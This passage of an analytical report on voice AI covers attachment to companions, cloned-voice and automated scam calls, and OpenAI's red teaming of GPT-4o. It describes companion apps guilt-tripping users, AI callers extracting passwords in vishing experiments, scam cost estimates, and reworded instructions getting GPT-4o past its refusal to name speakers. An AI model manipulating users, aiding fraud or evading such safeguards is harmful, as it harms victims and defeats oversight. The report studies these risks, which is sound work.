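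An average can easily miss a problem this concentrated. If one regular user in 1,000 became seriously dependent, that would be 100,000 people among 100 million users, but a trial of 981 would include only about one. Tests of a model's replies, such as those OpenAI has run on GPT-Live for emotional reliance, can't measure this dependence either, because they don't follow users. Researchers would need to recruit people who already talk to an AI for hours a day, then randomly vary something about the system, such as its warmth or response speed.

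### Older, younger and lonely people

Older people who live alone might gain most from a voice that answers them, and several small studies are encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. It also describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 and over who lived alone, had chronic pain and used a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly in the group with an enhanced routine, and depression fell in both groups. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reviews a study in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using Amazon's Alexa.

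The results look stronger than the study designs justify. People who feel better may use a smart speaker more, and both groups in the 12-week study had a voice assistant, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials of conversational agents and robots, with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups. Loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher. The result is not statistically significant and is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm.

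Studies of companion chatbots, mostly not specific to voice, also have mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study observed people's own choices, so cause and effect are hard to separate, as with the correlations with time in the MIT trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that AI companions are addictive for everyone, although people who join a study may find a companion less compelling than people who seek one out.

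The evidence on children comes mainly from surveys. The Digital Wellness Lab's *See what happens when we amplify youth voices* describes a late-2025 survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. They used chatbots mostly for learning and research, but also for advice and social connection. There seems to be no long randomised trial of voice companions with children, and a trial designed to make them attached would be hard to justify.

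*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third (33%) had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers warn that the loneliness may have come first. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI as a companion must also have human friends.

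Adults give similar answers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British survey, run for a trial, in which 33% said they had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so many of the 33% had done so only occasionally. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT were much more popular for this than dedicated companion apps. Neither survey separates voice from text.

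### From attachment to influence

Attachment to a voice system could make people easier to influence. It keeps them coming back, which would solve the problem of recruiting users that limits political chatbots. It may lead them to reveal what they care about and fear, which a persuader could use. They may also treat the system's advice like a friend's, or go along with it to avoid spoiling the relationship.

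*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes companion users who came to treat their AI's judgements and advice as reliable. One felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Such accounts make it plausible that attachment leads people to trust an AI's advice, but people may also become attached to an AI because its advice has been good. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but this does not show whether the trust or the dependence came first.

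No study seems to have made some people more attached to an AI and then measured whether it could change their opinions or decisions more easily. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a text model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

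The relationship-seeking versions raised distress at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and reliance by 2.7 points, on a scale that included acting on the AI's advice and using its information. Participants did not find these versions more helpful, so better advice does not seem to explain the added reliance. This is the best available hint that a bond can give an AI more influence. But the difference is small, the scale also counted wanting to discuss problems with the AI, and nobody tested whether participants would follow bad advice.

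People stayed attached even as some of their enjoyment faded. At first, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Distress at parting rose over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They found that the relationship-seeking versions had no benefit for emotional or social health. Attachment was greatest when the behaviour was only *moderately* relationship-seeking, so a voice that acts too much like a friend may put people off.

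Researchers could test the missing step by adding a final session to a trial like this one. The familiar AI would give half the participants mistaken but harmless advice, and an unfamiliar AI would give the other half the same advice. If people followed the familiar AI more often, and the difference was larger for the warm version than for the cold one, the bond would be the likely reason.

Companion apps already use emotional appeals for the simpler purpose of keeping people chatting. In an audit that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises, five of six apps answered a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out. These tactics kept members of the general public chatting for longer in an experiment, which shows that a chatbot can influence people who have no bond with it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that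 a line such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" arouses curiosity, while guilt usually depends on an existing closeness. Attached users might respond more strongly, particularly to guilt, but they might also have learned to ignore it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that long use alone doesn't give an AI much political influence. The effect may have been weak partly because the assistant's chosen subject, universal basic income, rarely came up. Only 44% of the people in the covert group ever had a conversation in which the assistant argued its side. The experiment also used an ordinary assistant and did not try to make anyone attached to it. A companion that somebody confides in every evening would have more opportunities to persuade, and perhaps a more receptive listener.

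## Scam calls, cloned voices and automated political calls

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice can exploit a bond that already exists, whereas an AI companion may need weeks to form a bond that gives it influence over someone. Clones attract much of the public worry about AI and the telephone, but many scam callers pretend to be a bank clerk or police officer whom the victim has never met. These callers need to answer questions convincingly more than they need a familiar voice, and fast responses could help them most with that.

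### Copying, conversing and calling in bulk

Reports of "AI scam calls" tend to treat three capabilities as one, though few calls require all of them: copying a known person's voice, holding an unscripted conversation in real time, and placing many calls cheaply.

| Type of call | Known voice | Live conversation | Many cheap calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded message from a "politician" to voters | Essential | Not needed | Essential |
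| Voice message from an "official" to a chosen target | Essential | Not needed | Not needed |
| Call from a "relative" in trouble | Helpful | Brief | Not needed |
| Call from a "bank" or "technical support" | Not needed | Essential | Helpful |
| Investment or romance fraud | Not needed | Over weeks, often in writing | Helpful |
| Political canvassing | Not needed | Essential | Essential |

Low latency matters mainly for conversation. A recorded message never has to reply, so it works equally well whether the software took a second or an hour to produce it. A caller posing as a relative in trouble may say only a few words, and a frightened parent is unlikely to notice long pauses. But a caller posing as a bank clerk has to answer questions for several minutes, and five seconds of silence after each one would annoy the victim and give them time to think.

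Voice cloning and live conversation tend to come from different products. ChatGPT speaks in preset voices, and OpenAI tests its models for unintended copying of a user's voice. Cloning services can imitate a speaker from a short recording, but not necessarily hold a conversation. A faster conversational model therefore adds little to a fraud that relies on a familiar voice, unless someone combines it with voice cloning.

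### How well people recognise a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone 220 American speakers. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be artificial. They judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical participant made that mistake only 11% of the time, so listeners weren't just calling every pair a match.

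In a second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Those scores are too low to be useful on the telephone, because most calls that sound like a relative are genuine. Suppose 10 in 1,000 such calls use a cloned voice, and listeners make errors at the rates that Barrington and colleagues measured. They would suspect 6 of the 10 clones, but also about 323 of the 990 real callers, so only about 1 in 55 of the calls they suspected would be fake. After a few false alarms, people would probably become less suspicious and miss more clones.

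Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that AI voice clones don't sound more human than real voices, although some AI-generated faces look more real than photographs. Listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment with new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%.

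Clones were much more convincing than generic AI voices, which do not copy a particular person. Listeners in a separate group called generic voices human 41% of the time and real voices 81%. But they rated the generic voices slightly more trustworthy, at 57.9 points out of 100 against 53.8 for the real ones. They gave these ratings before learning that any of the voices were artificial.

Lavan and colleagues used recordings of single sentences and removed breaths and background noise from all of them, including the human ones, which took away some cues that might reveal a real speaker. A phone line also removes detail from a voice, so the test may be closer to a real call than it seems. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which listeners were right 72% and 73% of the time. Listeners may have done better in those studies because the speech synthesis was older.

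All these listeners judged the voices of strangers or public figures. A mother who hears a clone of her daughter knows the real voice far better, but she is also more likely to panic. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) used clones of voices that listeners already knew, those of a university lecturer and two online content creators. Participants sometimes thought the clones sounded artificial, but according to the paper, the effects may differ for family and close friends.

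In the most relevant test, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned volunteers' voices and used them in simulated scam calls to the volunteers' relatives or friends. The calls appeared to come from a number the recipient trusted. The study was one of the smallest, with seven pairs of participants. They found the combination of cloned voice and trusted number highly persuasive, especially when the scam involved a family emergency. With so few people and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

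Teaching people to listen more carefully has had little success so far. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them any better at identifying those voices. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw only one immediate defence, a codeword agreed in advance that a scammer could not guess. A codeword works no matter how good the clone is, as long as people remember to ask for it.

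### Experiments with AI scam callers

Voice phishing, or vishing, is telephone fraud that aims to obtain information or money. In the best-known live test of vishing by AI, reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) recruited 240 paid volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company. The volunteers had agreed to a study involving phone calls, but learned only afterwards that the callers were AI and that one of their three calls was an attempted fraud. In that call, the AI asked for a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct line, all fictitious.

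Of the 240 participants, 52% disclosed the information, including 77% of those told only to act professionally and 33% of those given the most explicit warnings. These rates are higher than they would be in real life, because participants lost nothing by giving away an invented password. The effect of the warnings is more informative, because every group played the same game.

When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges, though some of this may be hindsight. If 82% had noticed and 52% disclosed, at least a third of all participants did both. People can recognise an AI without recognising a fraud, and this may become more common as honest businesses use AI callers too. OpenAI, for example, markets GPT-Live-1 for restaurant bookings and customer support.

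The system was cascaded, and its timing was poor. Its average silent delay before replying was 2.1 seconds or less in three quarters of calls and longer in the rest. About three quarters of participants noticed delays at least occasionally. Some complained that the caller cut them off or treated a lull as its turn to speak, and one suggested adding a few "mhmms". GPT-Live and its rivals have since improved on most of these faults, so a repeat with a current system would probably fool more people. But half of the participants disclosed information even to the slow version, so human timing was clearly not necessary.

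Of the 116 participants who did not disclose the information, 48 put the caller off without arguing, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an e-mail to the company's general address. Hanging up and calling back on a number from a bank card or an old contact works in much the same way. The person called does not have to judge whether the voice is real, and calling back protects against cloned voices, human impostors and false caller IDs.

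The largest successor is the 2026 survey by Heiding and colleagues described earlier, which used recordings and transcripts, not live calls. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% in the clone study. The higher rate mostly reflects suspicion of all callers, since participants recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. People who often used AI were no better at spotting it than people who never did.

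In that experiment, the call from a relative in distress used a cloned voice and had the highest compliance rate, at 36%. A donation request in a human voice had a rate of 32.6%. Because the stories differed as well as the voices, the experiment doesn't show how much the cloning contributed. A full-duplex design was also not enough to make a voice convincing. In non-scam recordings, listeners rated the full-duplex Llama model as significantly less human than the voice from Sesame.

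*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell humans from AI voices reading identical openings of scam calls, including every "uh" and pause. They were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The experiment used only two human and two AI voices, so the low score may reflect those particular speakers. Listeners said they relied on pauses, filler words and rhythm, which used to distinguish people from machines but which newer voice systems reproduce. Advice to listen for an awkward delay is going out of date for the same reason.

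No published study seems to have repeated the live calls with a full-duplex system, or varied the caller's response delay to test whether faster replies alone make people disclose more.

### Documented cases

In the best-documented political case, Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The recording could not respond to what they said. Barrington and colleagues put the number of recipients in the tens of thousands. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the 40-second recording with a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer received a $6 million fine, and the telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in June 2025.

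*The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes a case that involved a recording rather than a phone call or live conversation. The AI-generated audio appeared to capture a Maryland high-school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school placed the principal on leave, and threats against the family led to police protection at their home.

In 2025 impostors used cloned voices against a few chosen targets. The FBI warned in May that, since April, someone had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other officials. The messages tried to build rapport before seeking access to personal accounts. In July a State Department cable said an impostor had imitated the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The impostor left voicemails for at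 least two of them. By leaving a voicemail, an impostor avoids the hardest part of impersonating someone, which is answering questions that only the real person could answer.

In September 2026, Greek police broke up a group that had cloned the voices of victims' relatives, as Tsailari (2026) reports in *Νέα επικίνδυνη απάτη* ("New dangerous scam"). Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) adds that the group's members had assigned roles, that police arrested two of them near Athens, and that the proceeds probably exceeded 1 million euros. The group also used other pretexts and committed thefts, so the total did not come from cloned voices alone.

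In October, police in the United States said that scammers had imitated a specific sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). Five days later, Arshad (2026) reported a mother's case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. In the same article, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion said that a familiar voice lowers people's defences, and recommended a family safe word.

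Such reports deserve some caution, because scammers pretended to be grandchildren in trouble long before cloning existed, and frightened people readily hear the voice they expect. A victim who says "it was her voice" may have heard a clone or a stranger sobbing, and investigators often cannot tell which unless they recover the software or the audio. The Greek case is stronger evidence than a single victim's account because it rests on a police investigation that led to arrests.

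These cases all centre on a copied voice, but criminals are also starting to automate the conversation. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) relays a finding by the security company Group-IB that a fraud kit on sale to criminals now includes an AI caller, which poses as a bank representative and conducts the whole call without a human operator. The caller is a cascaded system built from ordinary commercial services. It doesn't need to copy a known person's voice because the bank employee is invented. KnowBe4 sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in such threats, and the fact that the kit is on sale doesn't show how many people it has defrauded.

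Automated conversation has lawful political uses too. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley, which told voters that it was an AI. There is no comparable public record of a conversational AI secretly calling voters on a large scale, though such a campaign would be harder to document than a recorded message because each call would be different.

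### What the loss figures count

Americans reported nearly 21 billion dollars in losses from internet crime in 2025, in more than a million complaints to the FBI, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). For the first time, the FBI's annual report also separately counted complaints that referred to AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of 893 million dollars, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

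Most of the $893 million in losses had little to do with telephone calls, as far as the categories show. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million came from investment scams, which can use AI for much besides voices. That leaves $261 million for all other AI-related crime. Besides voice clones, the FBI describes fake social profiles, identity documents and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The published totals therefore don't show how much was lost to cloned voices, let alone to live AI callers.

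The FBI says that its AI figures may be too low. This is likely, because victims can report AI only if they suspect it, and a good clone arouses no suspicion. But the figures may also include some calls that humans made, because people who have read about cloned voices may wrongly blame AI.

Figures by type of crime don't identify the technology either. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, lists 2025 losses of 2.1 billion dollars to fake technical or customer support, 929 million to romance and confidence fraud, and 798 million to people posing as government officials. A conversational AI caller would be most useful to scammers in these categories, but the figures don't separate cases in which the victim spoke to a person, a machine or no one.

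In early 2025 Hiya, which sells call protection, found AI-generated audio in one in four of the calls it reviewed from a network of numbers set up to attract unwanted calls. Hiya's list of uses for AI includes cloning voices, adapting scripts to a victim's location and removing a caller's foreign accent. Legitimate automated reminders can also use AI audio. The figure therefore doesn't show how many calls were fraudulent, or in how many an AI held a conversation.

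### What a call costs

OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer. Although OpenAI doesn't sell the service for fraud, the price can be used to estimate the cost of automated calls in general, including political canvassing. At that rate, an hour of talk costs $3, and a thousand ten-minute conversations cost $500.

Several costs come on top:

- the model that does the reasoning in the background, and the software that connects it
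- phone charges and the rental of numbers
- lists of people to call
- setting up the system and replacing it if the provider closes the account

For a fraudster, there is also the cost of collecting the money.

A human caller's cost depends on pay and on how much of the working day goes into conversation, since an employer also pays for dialling and waiting:

*cost per minute of talk = hourly pay ÷ (60 × share of paid time spent talking)*

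A caller who earns 15 dollars an hour and spends half the time talking costs 0.50 dollars per minute of talk, ten times as much as the voice layer. At 2 dollars an hour, the caller costs about 0.07 dollars per minute, and at 1.50 dollars an hour, the same as the voice layer. Automation therefore saves a lot where wages are high, but it might save nothing over the worst-paid callers once the other costs are included.

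The price of an automated scam call has fallen since 2024. Figueiredo and colleagues paid 38.5 cents for an average fraud attempt of 109 seconds. Of that, 28.8 cents went to recognising and producing speech, 6.5 to the language model and 3.2 to the phone connection. At GPT-Live-1's price, the speech would cost 9.1 cents. If the other two costs had stayed the same, the call would now cost about 19 cents, half as much.

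If an AI conversation has 65% of the effect of a human one, as in OpenAI's 2024 experiment, and costs a tenth as much, a political campaign would get 6.5 times the effect per dollar. But the effect in that experiment faded within a week, unpaid volunteers cost less than AI, and complying with the rules on AI calls would add to the cost.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* estimates that a phone scam using human callers at US wages would lose $27 an hour. A scammer would make $1 to $3 an hour with three of the six AI voices and lose money with the other three. Developing the system would take an engineer about 260 hours and cost $16,120. Recovering that would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calling.

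These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The income estimate relies on people who said they "would or might" comply with a recording, and a margin of 1 to 3 dollars could vanish if slightly fewer complied in practice. The payback period assumes one call at a time, but software can make many at once. With 100 simultaneous calls, payback would take between two and seven days, though a fraudster would still have to find enough victims and collect from them.

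### Whether callers are the bottleneck

If fraudsters already have all the callers they can use, cheaper ones will reduce their expenses without producing many more victims. The money they take depends on a chain of steps:

*money stolen = calls answered × share of people who agree to pay × average payment × share of the payments the thieves can keep*

Suppose a gang persuades 100 people a week to send money, but banks block 60 of the payments. If the gang's accounts can't handle more than the remaining 40, doubling its calls brings in no more money. The limit may also come earlier, if people don't answer calls from unfamiliar numbers or the gang has no good list of people to call.

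Telephone fraud was a large business before AI could hold a conversation, and its call centres are often in poorer countries where labour is cheap. US wages are therefore a poor basis for estimating what scammers would save by replacing people with AI. Heiding has replied that AI is more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries, but the research behind that reply was on phishing e-mails, which need no voice or phone line.

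Scammers do seem to have difficulty getting paid. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.3 billion of losses in 2025, more than half of the total, according to CU Times. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, so scammers would be likely to use them if ordinary bank transfers often failed. The large share may also reflect how many investment scams offer cryptocurrency as the investment.

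The phone number that a call displays also matters. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a 2019 study, describes ten phone-scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university who did not know about them beforehand. A false caller ID significantly increased how many people gave away their Social Security numbers. A better voice has no effect if nobody answers the call, and the Chinese borrowers ignored most of the AI debt collector's first-day calls.

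Targeting is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because AI can do that work too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent e-mails to 101 participants. Of those who received a message that an AI had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked on the link. The rate was the same for messages from human experts and 12% for generic messages. The AI's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. Each group had only about 25 people, so the match between AI and experts is approximate, but the advantage over generic messages is too large to be due to chance.

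Cheap callers could also increase fraud without removing any other obstacle, by making less promising victims worth a call. A scammer breaks even when

*share of conversations that succeed = cost per conversation ÷ money kept per success*

If a conversation costs 5 dollars and each success brings in 500, one conversation in 100 has to succeed for the scammer to break even. If it costs 0.50, one in 1,000 is enough. People who almost always see through such calls would then receive more of them, and speakers of languages that few professional scammers know might too. The success rate still can't fall too low, because even an automated scammer pays for conversations that lead nowhere. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether AI models will run a marketplace scam in writing, makes this point about the cost of the text a model has to process in every exchange.

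A shortage of callers probably doesn't limit the largest frauds, which already take billions of dollars and often run for weeks in writing. It is more likely to limit short, personal phone scams, where a person has to spend several minutes on each potential victim for a modest sum. By making conversation cheaper, voice AI should therefore lead first to more attempts and smaller losses per victim. The FBI's figures can't yet show whether this is happening, because the FBI only began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025.

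## Tests for copied voices, speaker identification and guesses about the speaker

A speech-to-speech model can copy a voice by accident because it processes the sound of a conversation as well as the words. It may also recognise who is speaking, guess at their background, or give them worse answers because of their accent. In a cascaded system, the language model receives only a transcript, which rules out most of these problems. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o was the first detailed account of how a developer tested for them.

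### The red teaming of GPT-4o

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and between them spoke 45 languages. They worked from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

1. Ten people tried early versions of the model, one exchange at a time.
2. Thirty people tried versions with the first safety measures, partly in longer conversations.
3. Sixty-five people tested improved measures in longer conversations that could include images.
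4. Sixty-five people held real-time conversations with near-final versions in the iPhone app.

Only the last phase closely resembled ordinary use. Red teaming can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, so OpenAI turned many of the findings into tests with numerical scores.

### When the model copies the user

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that such models learn to continue a stretch of audio, and that audio includes the user's voice. An accidental imitation may only be unsettling, but a model that copied any voice on request would make impersonation easy.

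OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices made with voice actors. Every model answer in the later training examples used the voice specified in the instructions. As a second defence, a separate classifier program checks the speech while GPT-4o is producing it. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the system blocks the audio and ends the conversation.

Two numbers describe how well the classifier works:

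*recall = copied voices caught ÷ all copied voices*

*precision = copied voices caught ÷ all conversations stopped*

OpenAI reports that in its tests the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice in every language (a recall of 1.0). Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, which means that 4 of every 100 English conversations it stopped had nothing wrong with them, as did 5 of every 100 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may cut off more conversations than necessary.

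In ordinary use, false alarms could make up a much larger share of the conversations the classifier stops, because real cases are rare, as they are with phone calls that use a relative's cloned voice. If half of the test conversations contained a copied voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier stopped about 4% of the normal ones. If the model copies a voice in 1 conversation in 10,000, the same classifier would stop about 400 normal conversations for each copied voice. OpenAI is unlikely to have released a product that cut off 4% of normal conversations, so the real rate of false alarms is probably far lower. It can't be calculated from the published figures, which don't include the share of test conversations that contained a copied voice.

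Perfect recall is also weaker evidence if the test was small, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials. A classifier that misses nothing in 300 trials could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%. Even so, accepting some false alarms in return for few misses makes sense, since most users can start a new conversation.

### Naming a speaker

A system that could name a stranger from their voice would be useful for surveillance. Someone with a recording of a protest or a café conversation could find out who was there, and people cannot change their voices as easily as they can cover their faces. The speaker may not be the person using the AI, and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists the exposure of background speakers as a separate privacy risk.

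OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice but to answer when the words themselves reveal the answer. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source if someone recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who says something unremarkable. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to legitimate requests rose from 70% to 83%, so the released model still refused about one legitimate request in six.

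A 2% failure rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying:

*chance of at least one answer = 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts*

If attempts were independent, 35 of them would give slightly better than even odds of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and the answer may be wrong, but a determined user can also look for wording that works better than the average request.

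In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that simple changes to the instructions got GPT-4o to try to name the speaker in most cases. The Princeton team collected recordings of 12 public figures from videos released after GPT-4o's training data ended, and discarded clips whose speaker the model could identify from a transcript. With the changed instructions, GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of requests, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it was right 11.5% of the time for the poet Ocean Vuong and 100% of the time for Donald Trump, with a median of about 46% across the 12 people.

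This shows that GPT-4o could still recognise voices and that its training had only discouraged it from saying so. The model had probably learned these voices from recordings that named the speaker, which would not exist for most private individuals. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's 98%, which presumably reflects more straightforward requests.

A system that can tell whether two recordings have the same speaker poses more risk to a private person, since a user may already have a sample of their voice. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o tended to refuse this task on one dataset and perform it on another, perhaps because the instructions differed. It also often refused harmless requests, such as counting the speakers in a recording.

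### Guesses about the speaker

OpenAI distinguishes ungrounded inferences about a speaker from sensitive trait attributions. An ungrounded inference is a claim that the audio alone could not support, such as one about someone's intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal record. GPT-4o should refuse to answer "How intelligent is this speaker?", for example. A sensitive trait attribution is a claim that the audio could plausibly support, such as one about accent or nationality. The model should answer a question about accent cautiously, for instance by saying that the speaker sounds British.

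The share of correct responses rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the released one. This score covers both kinds of request, so refusing to discuss an accent and judging a stranger's intelligence both count as errors. It therefore doesn't show how many of the remaining 16% of responses were harmful.

The distinction also assumes that a model asked about an accent will base its answer on the sound. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested this with speakers whose scripts suggested a different country from their accents. Three of the four systems mostly named the country suggested by the script, and described features of the voice that were not in the recording. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most 1 of 15 runs for any speaker. In a similar test of age, it gave a child's age in nearly all 40 runs and never an adult's, apparently because of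 the words. In these cases, a cautious phrase like "based on the audio" would have been misleading.

Some models also answer questions about a speaker that can hardly be answered from the voice alone. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) used real voice clips from the *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) to ask models about speakers' education, health, income, weight and social characteristics. Kimi-Audio, an openly available model, refused only 17% of these questions and got 34% of its answers right. A recruiter or insurer who trusted such guesses would usually be acting on false information, which can harm people as much as an accurate guess can.

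He and colleagues also tested whether explicit instructions would stop GPT-4o from judging emotions in a workplace setting. Given only a transcript, it always refused. Given recordings of actors who sounded happy or angry, it refused only 43.1% of the time. Of the clips it answered, it correctly identified 84.6% of the happy ones but only 48.3% of the angry ones, about the same as a coin toss. Rules that work in text may therefore need separate testing in speech.

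Researchers disagree on whether a model should guess a speaker's traits, such as age. *AudioTrust* (2025) counts any guess at age as a privacy failure, even "probably not elderly". Lin and colleagues used a benchmark that rewards correct guesses, so GPT-4o scored badly for refusing nearly all questions about age and gender. The same refusals would have scored well in *AudioTrust*. A reported improvement in "speaker understanding" may therefore mean that a model protects privacy less well.

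### Accent, sex and age

A model can treat speakers differently without stating a guess about them. To check for this, OpenAI used speech synthesis to ask GPT-4o the same questions in three of OpenAI's preset voices and in 27 English-language voices from speakers of both sexes and many countries. The four sets of questions tested general knowledge, academic subjects and common sense. GPT-4o did slightly, but not significantly, worse with the 27 voices on all four sets, and its refusals did not vary noticeably between voices.

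An average over 27 voices can hide a problem that affects only a few. If the model scored 5.7 points lower for 4 of the 27 speakers and no lower for the rest, the average would fall by 0.8 points. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) reports a 5.7-point gap when accents are compared separately. The researchers tested newer models from OpenAI and Google with 120 texts, each in 24 synthetic voices and four speaking styles, and asked a comprehension question about each text.

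| Accent | GPT-Realtime-2, correct answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models made nearly twice as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices as with the American ones. They also had gaps between age groups of 3.2 points (OpenAI) and 2.5 points (Google). A single Google speech synthesiser produced all the voices, so some of the difference may come from how it renders accents. Recordings of real speakers would be a better test, though they are harder to match for content and style.

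A speaker's accent can also affect how helpful the answer is. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models for advice in six accents, with one male and one female voice for each. Another AI model rated the 2,880 answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Women with Eastern European accents received the least helpful answers, averaging 3.15, compared with 3.62 for women with southern British accents. The tone was equally polite, but the advice was more often short and generic. Users would have difficulty noticing this because they don't hear the answers other speakers get.

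The overall effect of accent on these ratings was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, however, 18 human raters judged the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than those to American voices. Each combination of accent and sex had only one speaker, so the result could partly reflect those individual voices. The two weaker models produced nearly all the low-rated answers, while the best model, Qwen3-Omni, produced only 4 of 879, so better models may have smaller gaps.

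The evidence on the speaker's sex is less consistent. *AHELM* (2025) tested 14 audio models, most of which transcribed men and women about equally well. Where results differed, the direction depended on the dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with women in one dataset, while several other Gemini models did better with men in another. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) describes similar reversals in earlier research on speech recognition.

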